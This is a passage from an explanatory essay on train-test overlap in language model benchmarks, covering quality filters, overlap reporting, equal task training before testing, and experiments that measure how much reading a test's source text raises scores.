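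### How quality filters favour test-like text

Filtering web pages for quality may increase overlap further. Most of the web is poor training material, so developers train a small classifier to score each page and keep only the best. The Gaperon team suspected these filters after searching the public training data of OLMo, a family of open models. They found exact matches for about 1% of MMLU's questions in the data for the first OLMo, and for 24% in the data for OLMo 2. These are rough estimates, since a stock phrase such as "Which of the following statements is true?" also counts as a match.

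To see whether filtering could be responsible, they hid 35 test items among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). Each item was a separate document with the question, any answer choices and the solution. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four filters: the ones used for OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, one that scores educational value, and their own.

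The OLMo 2 filter, which came from the DataComp-LM project and is known as DCLM, put all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K items in its top 5%. Suppose that a developer keeps only that top 5%:

- Before filtering, the 25 items are among 100,000 documents, a share of 0.025%.
- After filtering, the same 25 items are among 5,000 documents, a share of 0.5%.

The share rose by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.025 = 20. If a filter keeps a fraction k of all documents and a fraction f of the test items, the items' share changes by a factor of f/k. Here f is 1 and k is 0.05, which gives the factor of 20. A filter that keeps test items at the same rate as documents overall has f = k and leaves their share unchanged. The filter creates no new copies, but a developer who trains on the same amount of text as before, by starting from a larger crawl or repeating the selected pages, will show the model each item about 20 times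 as often.

According to the team, DCLM learned to score this kind of writing highly. Its developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from two kinds of good example: synthetic instructions with answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive. Both tend to have a short question followed by a direct explanation, as test items do. The educational filter also ranked test items highly. The team's own filter, trained on broader judgements of accuracy, clarity and usefulness, gave them no noticeable advantage.

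All 25 items ranked in the top 5%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The artificial set-up is a bigger concern, because a leaked question on a real web page usually sits among menus, adverts and other questions, which might lower its rank. A filter also cannot add pages to a crawl, so it could have contributed to the rise from 1% to 24% only if OLMo 2's pipeline kept pages that the earlier one had discarded or never collected.

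The experiment also tested item contamination rather than source overlap, because the team hid complete test items with their answers. Extending the result to source text is an inference. It is reasonable for forum threads, study guides and worked solutions, which look much like the examples that DCLM learned from. It is weaker for Wikipedia articles and news reports, which are not written as questions and answers. Hiding a benchmark's source pages in the same way would test the inference directly.

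### Calls to keep the sources apart

The Gaperon team recommends "using different sources to pretrain models and to evaluate their downstream performance". They had left a books corpus out of their training data because of copyright concerns. Early on, they noticed that their model trailed others on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, whose passages come from that corpus. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the sources and how much from real differences in ability, and they expect anyone working with very large corpora to have the same difficulty. They also say they did not remove test items from their own training data, partly because they would be competing with models whose developers had not done so either.

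Spiesberger and colleagues want training and test data to be strictly separated, with the separation verified on open corpora, and say that for language models "true hold-out has never been tried". OpenAI now warns that when a benchmark comes from public material, exposure during training "can silently inflate scores". It advises developers who use such benchmarks to run extra contamination tests, and has begun to invest in privately written benchmarks. Its emphasis has changed since the GPT-3 paper, but its position has not quite reversed. The warning followed an audit of coding tasks whose solutions are public, and in the GPT-3 paper Brown and colleagues had already withheld scores on tests where the source text was the answer.

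### How much does the dependence matter?

The strongest reply is that the test is not independent of the model, but the argument from learning theory doesn't show how much this affects scores. In the formula above, it establishes only that r is greater than zero. Δ could be 10 points, a tenth of a point or even negative, as the lower scores of some models on familiar passages suggest.

More advanced theory does not supply the missing number. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, limit the bias by the amount of information I that a model carries about the data used to score it. For n independent items marked right or wrong, the limit is

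|bias| ≤ √(I / 2n)

where the unit of I is the nat, about 1.4 bits. With 1,000 items, guaranteeing a bias of at most 1 point requires I to be no more than 0.2 nats for the whole test. If the model carries just one nat per item, the limit rises to 71 points, which rules out almost nothing. A model that has read all the source articles could easily carry that much information about the items, most of it useless for answering the questions. The limit is only a ceiling, and the true bias may be far below it.

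Test set reuse also offers a precedent for a broken assumption doing little harm. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), reusing a test of n items to choose among k models can in theory bias the result by up to √(k/n), or 10 points for 100 models and 10,000 items. Yet studies that rebuilt popular benchmarks found that the originals still tracked progress after years of reuse, and Miller and colleagues found the same for SQuAD. This is only partly reassuring, because a second test from the same source can reveal overuse of the first but not overlap between that source and the pretraining data.

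Measuring Δ requires comparing models trained on a text with models that were not, using the same questions. Song and colleagues define a similar quantity, the gap between a model's benchmark score and its score with contamination removed as far as possible. They cannot observe the second score, so they look for indirect evidence. They pass each question through several copies of a model that delete parts of it, reword it and add irrelevant material, then ask another copy to answer from the combined result. Accuracy should be no higher than when the question is passed on unchanged, but for many models it was. They take the improvement as a sign that scattered clues helped the model recall the test. Seeing a question worded in several ways might also explain it, and in either case the improvement does not show how many points of the original score depend on earlier exposure.

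## The view that a score should be read relative to what the model has read

The difference r × Δ is an error only if someone wants to know how well a model handles text it has not read. Researchers who hold a third view therefore use overlap to work out what a score is evidence of, rather than dismissing it as harmless or treating it as a flaw that spoils the test. Zhang and colleagues, for example, prefer the term "train-test overlap" to "contamination" partly because they think overlap is "not necessarily a negative".

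### Tests of knowledge and tests of reading

The view is easiest to accept for closed-book tests of knowledge, where a model has to get the facts from its training. If a developer deleted every article on steam engines from the corpus, a test about steam engines would be independent of the model, but the model would also lack the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Correcting the score on such a test for Δ, the gain from having read the source, would make no sense.

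Overlap still matters for a knowledge test if the test samples the best-known parts of its subject. SQuAD, for instance, drew on the most linked-to articles in Wikipedia. If a knowledge test used the same articles, and a model knew 90% of the facts in them but only 50% of the facts in obscure ones, the model's score would overstate its knowledge of Wikipedia as a whole.

Overlap with pretraining data changes what claim a reading test score supports. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a model pretrained on Wikipedia has probably already read them. Its score is a valid measure of how well it answers questions about familiar text. A law firm that wants a model to answer questions about new contracts needs evidence from text the model hasn't seen.

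### The argument for covering everything

A stronger form of the view is that developers should want as much overlap as possible. If they can bring every common task inside the training distribution (the range of material the training data samples), a model that does well only on familiar kinds of task will still do nearly everything people ask of it. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a "fundamental objection" to their own work on benchmarks and shallow generalisation.

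*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing training data that resembles benchmark examples. The researchers sampled 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of their pool, and scored each by its similarity to the examples. They then trained a classifier to predict these scores for the whole pool and kept the highest-ranked documents. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the nearest benchmark example, so the method seems mostly to find related material rather than copies.

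Whether coverage is enough depends on what a user asks for. Let w be the share of a user's requests that are of familiar kinds, F the model's success rate on those, and U its success rate on the rest. Its overall success rate is

w × F + (1 − w) × U

In a hypothetical case, a model succeeds on 90% of familiar tasks (F) and 40% of unfamiliar ones (U). If 95% of a user's tasks are familiar (w = 0.95), that user sees a success rate of 87.5%, while a user with w = 0.6 sees 70%. A benchmark made entirely of familiar material gives 90%, which is close enough for the first user but badly misleading for the second.

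Spiesberger and colleagues cite François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep learning library, and a conversation between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Chollet and Sutton both describe the goal of coverage and criticise it. *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a forum post, reproduces Chollet's argument from July 2024. Chollet distinguishes retrieving a memorised method, such as the steps for solving ax + b = c, from devising a method for an unfamiliar kind of problem. He wrote that language models on their own could do only the first, so developers had to give them a "dense sampling" of everything there is to know and do. In the terms above, Chollet thought U was very low. One commenter objected that the two abilities might differ only in degree, as a weaker model differs from a stronger one. Much stronger models have appeared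 since July 2024.

Sutton doubts that w can get close to 1. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Sutton describes the "dream" that developers can teach a model everything in advance, and rejects it because the world is too big. People become useful in a job by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no corpus contains. Patel was more optimistic, saying that earlier systems could barely do basic arithmetic while newer ones could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so models looked to be generalising more widely. Sutton replied that nobody knows what information the models had already received, which made them "so uncontrolled, so unknown" as objects of study. Sutton was arguing against language models in general, but this complaint is also a good reason to publish their training data.

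Spiesberger and colleagues call the coverage objection valid and make two replies. First, they argue that developers who aim for coverage should say so, because they have given up standard learning theory's assumption that the test is separate from the training data. Someone who favours coverage can easily accept this, since it changes how developers describe a score, not how they train the model.

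The second reply is that even perfect "hidden interpolation", or filling the gaps between training examples, may work less well in practice than generalising to new kinds of problem. A model might handle every common type of contract, then fail when a new law creates another type, and its users would have had no warning of where its coverage ended. This is plausible, but the authors say only that it is possible. They cite two papers for it, one titled *Learning in high dimension always amounts to extrapolation*. If that is right, it is not obvious where interpolation stops for data as complicated as text.

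### Reporting overlap with every score

If the meaning of a score depends on what the model has read, anyone interpreting the score needs to know what that was. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who publish results on a public test should either release their training data or publish overlap statistics for that test. They compare this to the norm of reporting confidence intervals with statistical estimates. Developers could choose how to measure overlap, as long as they described their method clearly.

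Zhang and colleagues reached their count of nine developers out of 30 by searching papers, technical reports and websites for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was not counted because its report gave too little detail about the method. They contacted every developer they had not counted, and obtained new information about three more models. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested in a plan for all developers to run the same scripts on the same tests, but it was not widely adopted, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

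Disclosure has not improved much since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they reveal about their models, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and still lists the reporting of train-test overlap as a problem. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. Both had published overlap analyses in time for Zhang and colleagues' count. The index covers many topics besides overlap, and the set of companies has changed, so the drop in the average is only a rough indication of how disclosure about overlap has changed.

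Some researchers report overlap in detail. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It uses the full instructions on both sides to check for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This could catch a reworded task that a search for shared phrases would miss. But the check covers only those 1,535 tasks, and assessing source overlap also requires information about the pretraining corpus.

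Overlap percentages count different kinds of match alike and can miss source overlap entirely, which matters especially for tests made from public text. Zhang and colleagues examined matches between various tests and the Pile, a public training corpus. The matches for one set of online comments came from quoted news stories. Some matches for a law school admission test were stock phrases from its questions, and some for a mathematics test were leaked problems. A search for shared words will find a SQuAD passage in the corpus, because the test item includes the passage. It may find no match for a knowledge question that somebody wrote from an article in new words, even if the model has read the article many times.

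### Giving every model the same task training

The other practice that follows from this view is to prepare the models equally before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare training on the test task to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

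By "training on the test task" the authors mean any use of knowledge about a test when preparing a model, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. The model need not see a single test item. They suspected that developers had begun to do more of this in late 2023, so they divided 56 models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted the equation

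A = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θ × N + g

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the compute used to pretrain it. Below the threshold c₀, accuracy stays at g, the level expected from guessing, and above it accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next they fine-tuned all the models on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. As a check, they fine-tuned copies of older models. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and training both groups further removed the difference.

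They also changed the format of some tests. In the multiple-choice format, a model gets four lettered options and picks one. In the cloze format, it gets only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The table gives the newer models' lead in each case. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Test and format | Lead before equal training | Lead after equal training |
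|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | About 7 points | Not significant |
| GSM8K, written answers | About 19 points | Not significant |
| MMLU, cloze | Not significant | – |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, cloze | Not significant | – |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Roughly as on MMLU | Not significant |

The newer models therefore led on MMLU largely because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than because they knew more. Equal training also moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and by as many as 21.

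Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how far two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with equal training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. They excluded six other benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on tests in general.

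Fine-tuning also needs suitable training data, which many tests lack, and the choice of data can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on which dataset they used for fine-tuning. They propose a method that needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for good answers. The model practises first on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions themselves, where it gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

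Fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but this lead almost disappeared once every model had received the same practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead. When Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the test questions, the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the other, which suggests that the practice caused little overfitting.

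### What equal training leaves unequal

These results make a good case that equal training is fairer to models whose developers did not prepare them for a test. It does much less about source text. As a simplification, suppose that a model's score is the sum of its general ability A, its familiarity with the task T, and the benefit E of having read the test's sources. Equal training makes T about the same for models i and j, so the difference between their scores becomes

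(Aᵢ − Aⱼ) + (Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

If only one of the models was trained on the sources, its advantage remains in the comparison. If both were trained on them and benefited equally, E cancels out of the comparison but still raises both scores.

The fine-tuning data could change E only if it contained the test's source text, which it usually does not. SQuAD's training questions, for example, are about different articles from its test questions. Wang and Heckel point out that much of the official training data for MMLU consists of reading-comprehension questions, while the test covers general knowledge. Training on such data teaches a model how to take the test but not the facts needed to answer it.

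Comparing models can miss an advantage they share. On HellaSwag in the cloze format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones, yet Meta estimated that overlap raised its Llama 3 models' scores by about 14 points. Both results could be right if the older models had also read WikiHow. Using computation as a baseline may also hide some of the effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so models trained on more text count as having used more computation. If these models do better partly because they have read more of the sources, the equation attributes that gain to computation.

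Equal training also doesn't show how a model would do on unfamiliar sources. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues found that rankings carried over from one benchmark to another, even between medicine and common sense. That gives some reason to expect the rankings to hold for private documents, but all 24 benchmarks are public, and several draw on Wikipedia or other widely copied text. Rankings also don't show how far every model's score might fall. The law firm could use them to choose a model, but it would have to test that model on contracts outside its training data to find out how often it misreads a new one.

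## Does reading the source without the answers raise scores?

Researchers need to control what a model reads to measure Δ, the gain from having read a test's source text. A few teams have trained models with and without particular texts, and others have compared test items whose sources are more or less common on the web. They found little gain when the prompt includes the source text and the answer is newly written, and a large gain when the model has to answer from memory. The evidence is least clear for tests such as HellaSwag, where the correct answer comes directly from the source text.

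### Adding test texts to a small model's training data

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained three versions of GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch. They trained all three on the same 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The first version had no other training data, the second added the texts of four tests without the answers, and the third added those texts followed by the test prompts and the correct answers. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

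Two of the tests, SQuAD and MMLU, appeared in earlier sections. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative in tone. In CNN/Daily Mail, it summarizes a news article, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the summary shares with a reference summary.

| Test | Measure | No added material | Texts only | Texts, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | F1 | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
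| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |

SQuAD is the best check on the background-information argument. Training on the passages raised the score by 0.7 points, and training on the questions and answers as well raised it by 2.4. Scores varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs of the first two versions, so the smaller gain is probably real. That gain is still small compared with the effect of ordinary training. OpenAI's GPT-2-small, with the same number of parameters, scored 15.1, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data.

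The summaries improved by 2.1 ROUGE-1 points when the model had read the articles, and by 4.0 when it had also read the reference summaries. The 2.1-point gain is less certain than the one on SQuAD because the runs with no added material varied by 1.3 points. An automatic judge of writing quality rated the summaries from the model that had read only the articles as more fluent but slightly less coherent and less relevant.

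The 6.6-point gain on SST-2, the largest apparent effect of text alone, is weak evidence that reading the source helps. Of the 67,349 sentences in the test, 37,569 are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 55.8% and beat all three versions. A model could go from 48% to 55% just by answering "positive" more often. On MMLU, all three versions scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly show whether reading had helped. The added MMLU texts also included the answer choices, which goes beyond source overlap.

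As Jiang and colleagues added more copies of the texts, scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first, started to fall at about 10 copies, and at 20 copies were sometimes lower than with no added material. They caution that this pattern may not hold for every dataset. They also deleted training documents that an overlap check had flagged, and in some cases scores stayed about the same even with over 30% of the tokens removed.

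### Test items compared with similar items

A model that does better after reading test material may have learned something about those particular items, or may only have practised that kind of text and task. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They started with OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and divided each dataset into three equal parts: one for fine-tuning, one for testing, and one of "in-domain" items used for neither.

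One copy of the model received extra pretraining on the test items with answers, and another received the same amount on the in-domain items with answers. Both copies were then fine-tuned, along with a baseline model that had no extra pretraining. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and the Children's Book Test, and ROUGE-L for three summarisation tests. ROUGE-L is related to ROUGE-1 but takes word order into account.

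| Test | Baseline | Extra in-domain items | Extra test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Children's Book Test | 19.8 | 45.1 | 53.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 18.2 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 25.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| XSum | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.1 |

On SQuAD, training on other items of the same kind produced 94% of the gain from training on the test items themselves, and the remaining half a point is within the variation between runs. So even when a model has been trained on the test passages, questions and answers, most of its improvement may come from practice with that kind of item.

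On the Children's Book Test, by contrast, test items raised the score by about 9 points more than similar items did, a gap roughly ten times the variation between runs. The missing word is part of the source text, so this result fits the distinction GPT-3's developers drew between this test and QuAC.

Palavalli and colleagues did not test training on passages without answers. They regard training on a test's inputs alone as a legitimate technique, called transductive learning, though they expect it to improve scores the way any text from the same domain would. They did test the opposite, training a model on SQuAD's questions and answers without the passages. It scored 51.9, nearly 4 points below the baseline. They suspect the format was too different from the test's for the model to benefit.

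Both studies used small models of a 2019 design, and larger models memorise more. A gain of 0.7 points from the texts alone, in a model that scores 9 out of 100 on SQuAD, is weak evidence about a model that answers nearly every question correctly. The case that familiar passages are harmless would be much stronger if larger models showed similarly small gains.

### A larger experiment on translation

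Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on 325 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as Jiang and colleagues' models. The models translated test items from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. The team first deleted 681 test items that already overlapped heavily with the training data, so that the comparison would start from an uncontaminated model.

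Training a new model for every condition would have cost too much, so the team trained one clean model of each size and saved checkpoints along the way. They continued training from these checkpoints, replacing a small part of the data with test material. This could be the sentence to translate, the reference translation, or both together in the format of the test. For a German item reporting that Diego Cocca is to be Mexico's new football coach, the added text might be only the German sentence, only its English translation, or the pair. The team also varied the number of copies of the test material (1, 10 or 100) and when they appeared in training.

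Training on the source and its translation together raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Training on only one of the two had small effects that varied by language, and extra copies made little difference.

As a control, the team tested the same models on WMT 2024, which they had not added to the training data. Better translation ability should raise scores on both tests, while memorising the 2023 items should raise only the 2023 score. Models trained on one side of the 2023 items improved about equally on both tests, so that training gave them almost no advantage specific to those items. Models trained on the pairs improved by up to 26 BLEU more on the 2023 test than on the 2024 one.

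If training on the English side alone has so little effect, GPT-3's higher German-to-English score on items with one-language matches is more likely due to easier sentences than to copying. But GPT-3 was more than 20 times larger than the biggest model in this experiment, so it may have benefited more from such training.

One finding counts against the background-information argument. The team also added each sentence and its translation as two separate, unlinked documents. This raised scores more than adding the translation alone, even when the two documents appeared at different points in training. The extra gain was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. Models may therefore be able to connect facts that no single document connects. If so, a passage without its questions might help a little more when another document in the corpus discusses the same point. The team ran each condition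 only once, so small differences like this one could be due to chance.

### HellaSwag's two sources

HellaSwag allows a comparison without any new training. Some of its items come from WikiHow pages, which are common in web corpora, and others come from ActivityNet, a collection of video captions. For the ActivityNet items, the correct ending is the original next caption. The Gaperon team scored several models on each part separately.

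| Model | ActivityNet | WikiHow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2 | 77.7 | 14.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7 | 72.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 67.3 | 11.0 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 53.3 | 62.3 | 9.0 |
| CroissantLLM | 50.7 | 54.9 | 4.2 |
| Gaperon-Young-1.5B | 48.8 | 53.8 | 5.0 |

Gemma 2 2B, from Google, leads Gaperon-Young-1.5B by 14.4 points on ActivityNet items and 23.9 on WikiHow items. To see how much each part adds to the overall gap, one needs the number of items in each. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, count 3,243 ActivityNet items (32.3%) and 6,799 WikiHow items (67.7%) in the validation set. The gap is then

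0.323 × 14.4 + 0.677 × 23.9 = 4.65 + 16.18 = 20.83

WikiHow items account for 16.18 points of the 20.83-point gap, or 78%. (The overall scores that the Gaperon team report differ by 21.2 points, because their own model's overall score is slightly lower than its scores on the two parts imply.) The 78% figure overstates WikiHow's importance, because WikiHow supplies two-thirds of the items and would account for most of the gap even if Gemma led by the same margin on both parts. If Gemma had led by 14.4 points on both, the overall gap would have been 14.4 points, so its larger lead on WikiHow items adds 0.677 × (23.9 − 14.4) = 6.4 points. Familiarity with WikiHow could account for all 6.4 points, but only if nothing else gives stronger models a particular advantage on those items.

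#### Why stronger models might be better at WikiHow items

Something other than reading the source probably raises scores. Zellers and colleagues report that HellaSwag's machine-written wrong endings average 41 tokens for WikiHow, against 13 for ActivityNet. They point out that this gives the language model that wrote them three times as many chances to make a noticeable mistake. A stronger model should be better at noticing these mistakes.

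Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label mistakes in every validation item and compared a sample of its labels with those of human annotators. It labeled 93% of WikiHow items as having nonsensical wrong endings, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", compared with 68% of ActivityNet items. ActivityNet items more often had several acceptable endings (12% against 6%) or errors in the opening (46% against 24%), which would lower even an excellent model's score. Every model the researchers tested scored higher on WikiHow items.

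They also deleted the openings or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B chose the right ending for 47% of items without the opening and 62% with it. The researchers attribute this to flaws in the endings rather than just contamination. Those flaws probably explain much of the effect, but the experiment can't rule out memorization, because a model trained on a WikiHow page might also assign its wording a higher probability without the opening.

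Older results point the other way. In 2019, BERT-Large scored 54.7% on ActivityNet items and 42.9% on WikiHow items, and the first GPT model scored 46.4% and 39.8%. Neither BERT's pretraining data nor GPT's, which was all books, included WikiHow. People did slightly better on WikiHow items (96.5% against 94.0%). This is what one would expect if reading WikiHow helped. However, Zellers and colleagues had used BERT to select the wrong endings that confused it most, and they fine-tuned both models on HellaSwag's training set. The wrong endings were not selected to confuse the models in the table above, and those models were not fine-tuned on HellaSwag, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

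#### Items with exact matches

The Gaperon paper then looks for WikiHow items in OLMo-2's training data. For 19% of them, it finds the last sentence of the opening followed by the right ending, word for word. OLMo-2-1B's 4.3-point advantage was on these items, where it scored 76.7%, compared with 72.4% on WikiHow items in general.

The other seven models in the comparison, which had different training data, also scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher on the matched items (1.6 on average). Either these items are easier or the same pages are in those models' corpora too. If the items are easier, about 3 points of OLMo-2's advantage remain. The matched items are 13% of the whole test (19% of 67.7%), so 3 points on them would add only about 0.4 points to the overall score.

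This figure probably understates total source overlap, because the search covered only exact matches, but it is still far below the 14 points that Meta estimated for Llama 3. The difference may be partly because video captions are presumably rarer on the web than WikiHow pages. An overlap check would then put many ActivityNet items in the clean subset, so comparing flagged and clean items would partly mean comparing easier and harder sources. The simplest way to settle this would be to train the same model with and without WikiHow pages and test both versions on the two parts of HellaSwag.

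### When the model has to answer from memory

There is much less doubt about closed-book questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a model's training data were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough. They read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

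The number of relevant documents still predicted accuracy well. On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers checked how accurately people answered questions from Natural Questions when they could see the necessary text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

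To test this more directly, the researchers picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from C4, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletions, but hardly changed on questions that had few, which the original model had rarely answered correctly anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and reduced training by the same proportion, which may explain part of the fall.

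When the prompt contained the facts, accuracy no longer rose with the number of relevant pretraining documents. Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo family of open models a 300-word Wikipedia extract with each question from Natural Questions. Accuracy improved most for rare facts, and the models now did slightly worse on questions with more relevant documents, much as people did. This suggests that having read about a subject doesn't make a passage much easier to understand, though a small benefit could be hidden because the questions about rare subjects were easier.

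#### The same questions with and without the text

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with one model, Llama 3 8B, and one set of 4,609 questions about 265 texts. The texts and questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long articles and short books. The researchers continued the model's pretraining on material from the texts, without the questions, and then tested it with and without extracts from the texts in the prompt.

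Training Llama 3 on the original texts lowered its closed-book accuracy from 39.5%. The researchers suggest that so much training on a narrow set of texts may have harmed the model's general ability, and that it saw each fact in too few forms to learn it properly. They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about the relationships among them, which produced 455 million tokens from 1.3 million tokens of source text. Training on this material improved accuracy greatly.

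| What the prompt contains | Original Llama 3 8B | After training on the rewritten texts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 39.49 | 56.22 | 16.73 |
| The question and extracts | 60.35 | 62.60 | 2.25 |

The gain was seven times larger without the extracts. Both rows are for the same questions and the same trained model, so easier questions can't explain the difference.

Even the 2.25 points may overstate the effect on a test like SQuAD. A QuALITY text is about 5,000 tokens long, and the model received only the extracts that a search program ranked most relevant. The program found the right text for 99.6% of questions, but not necessarily the right part of it. A model that had learned the text could fill in what the extracts left out, whereas a SQuAD paragraph always contains the answer. GPT-4's rewriting also spelled out connections that the original left implicit.

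The original texts' failure to raise scores suggests that finding a text in a corpus, as overlap checks do, is weak evidence that a model has learned its contents. A model may learn almost nothing from an obscure short story that appears once. A popular article of the kind SQuAD uses is more like the rewritten QuALITY texts, because copies and summaries of it are all over the web, and models are likely to know it well.

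### Task types in order of apparent benefit

The table orders tasks from smallest to largest apparent benefit. The order is approximate because the studies used different models and measures. The table omits sentiment classification, where the only result here came from models that did worse than giving the same answer every time.

| Task | What the source can add to the prompt | Apparent gain from the source alone |
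|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | Little, unless both languages appear together | Close to zero |
| Answering questions about a passage in the prompt | Familiarity with the passage | Zero to 3 points |
| Summarising an article in the prompt | Familiarity with the article | About 2 ROUGE-1 points in one small model |
| Choosing or filling in missing source text | The answer itself | Under 1 point to about 9 |
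| Answering closed-book questions | The facts that the answer requires | About 17 points on QuALITY |

For questions about a passage, the upper figure comes from GPT-2's results on CoQA documents that were in its training data. The controlled experiments on SQuAD and QuALITY gave smaller gains. For questions that ask the model to supply missing source text, the range runs from the result for exact matches in HellaSwag to the result for the Children's Book Test, where the training data included the complete test items and not just the books.

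## Do gains spread to test items the model has never seen?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a model gains from having read the text behind a particular test item. But people often post the same question on forums and problem sites in different words. When a test is built from one thread, the others remain on the web, and a model can learn the answer from any of them. Training on such threads might also improve its answers to questions that don't closely resemble any in the corpus.

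### ELI5 and its paraphrases

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of a test made from a forum. It contains about 270,000 threads from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where Reddit users ask for simple explanations. The reference answer is the highest-rated reply. Because the question and answer both come straight from the thread, pretraining data that includes the thread also includes the test item and its answer.

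Fan and colleagues knew that a model could do well by memorising related questions. They compared every pair of questions using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight, and drew the validation and test questions only from those that weren't closely similar to any other question.

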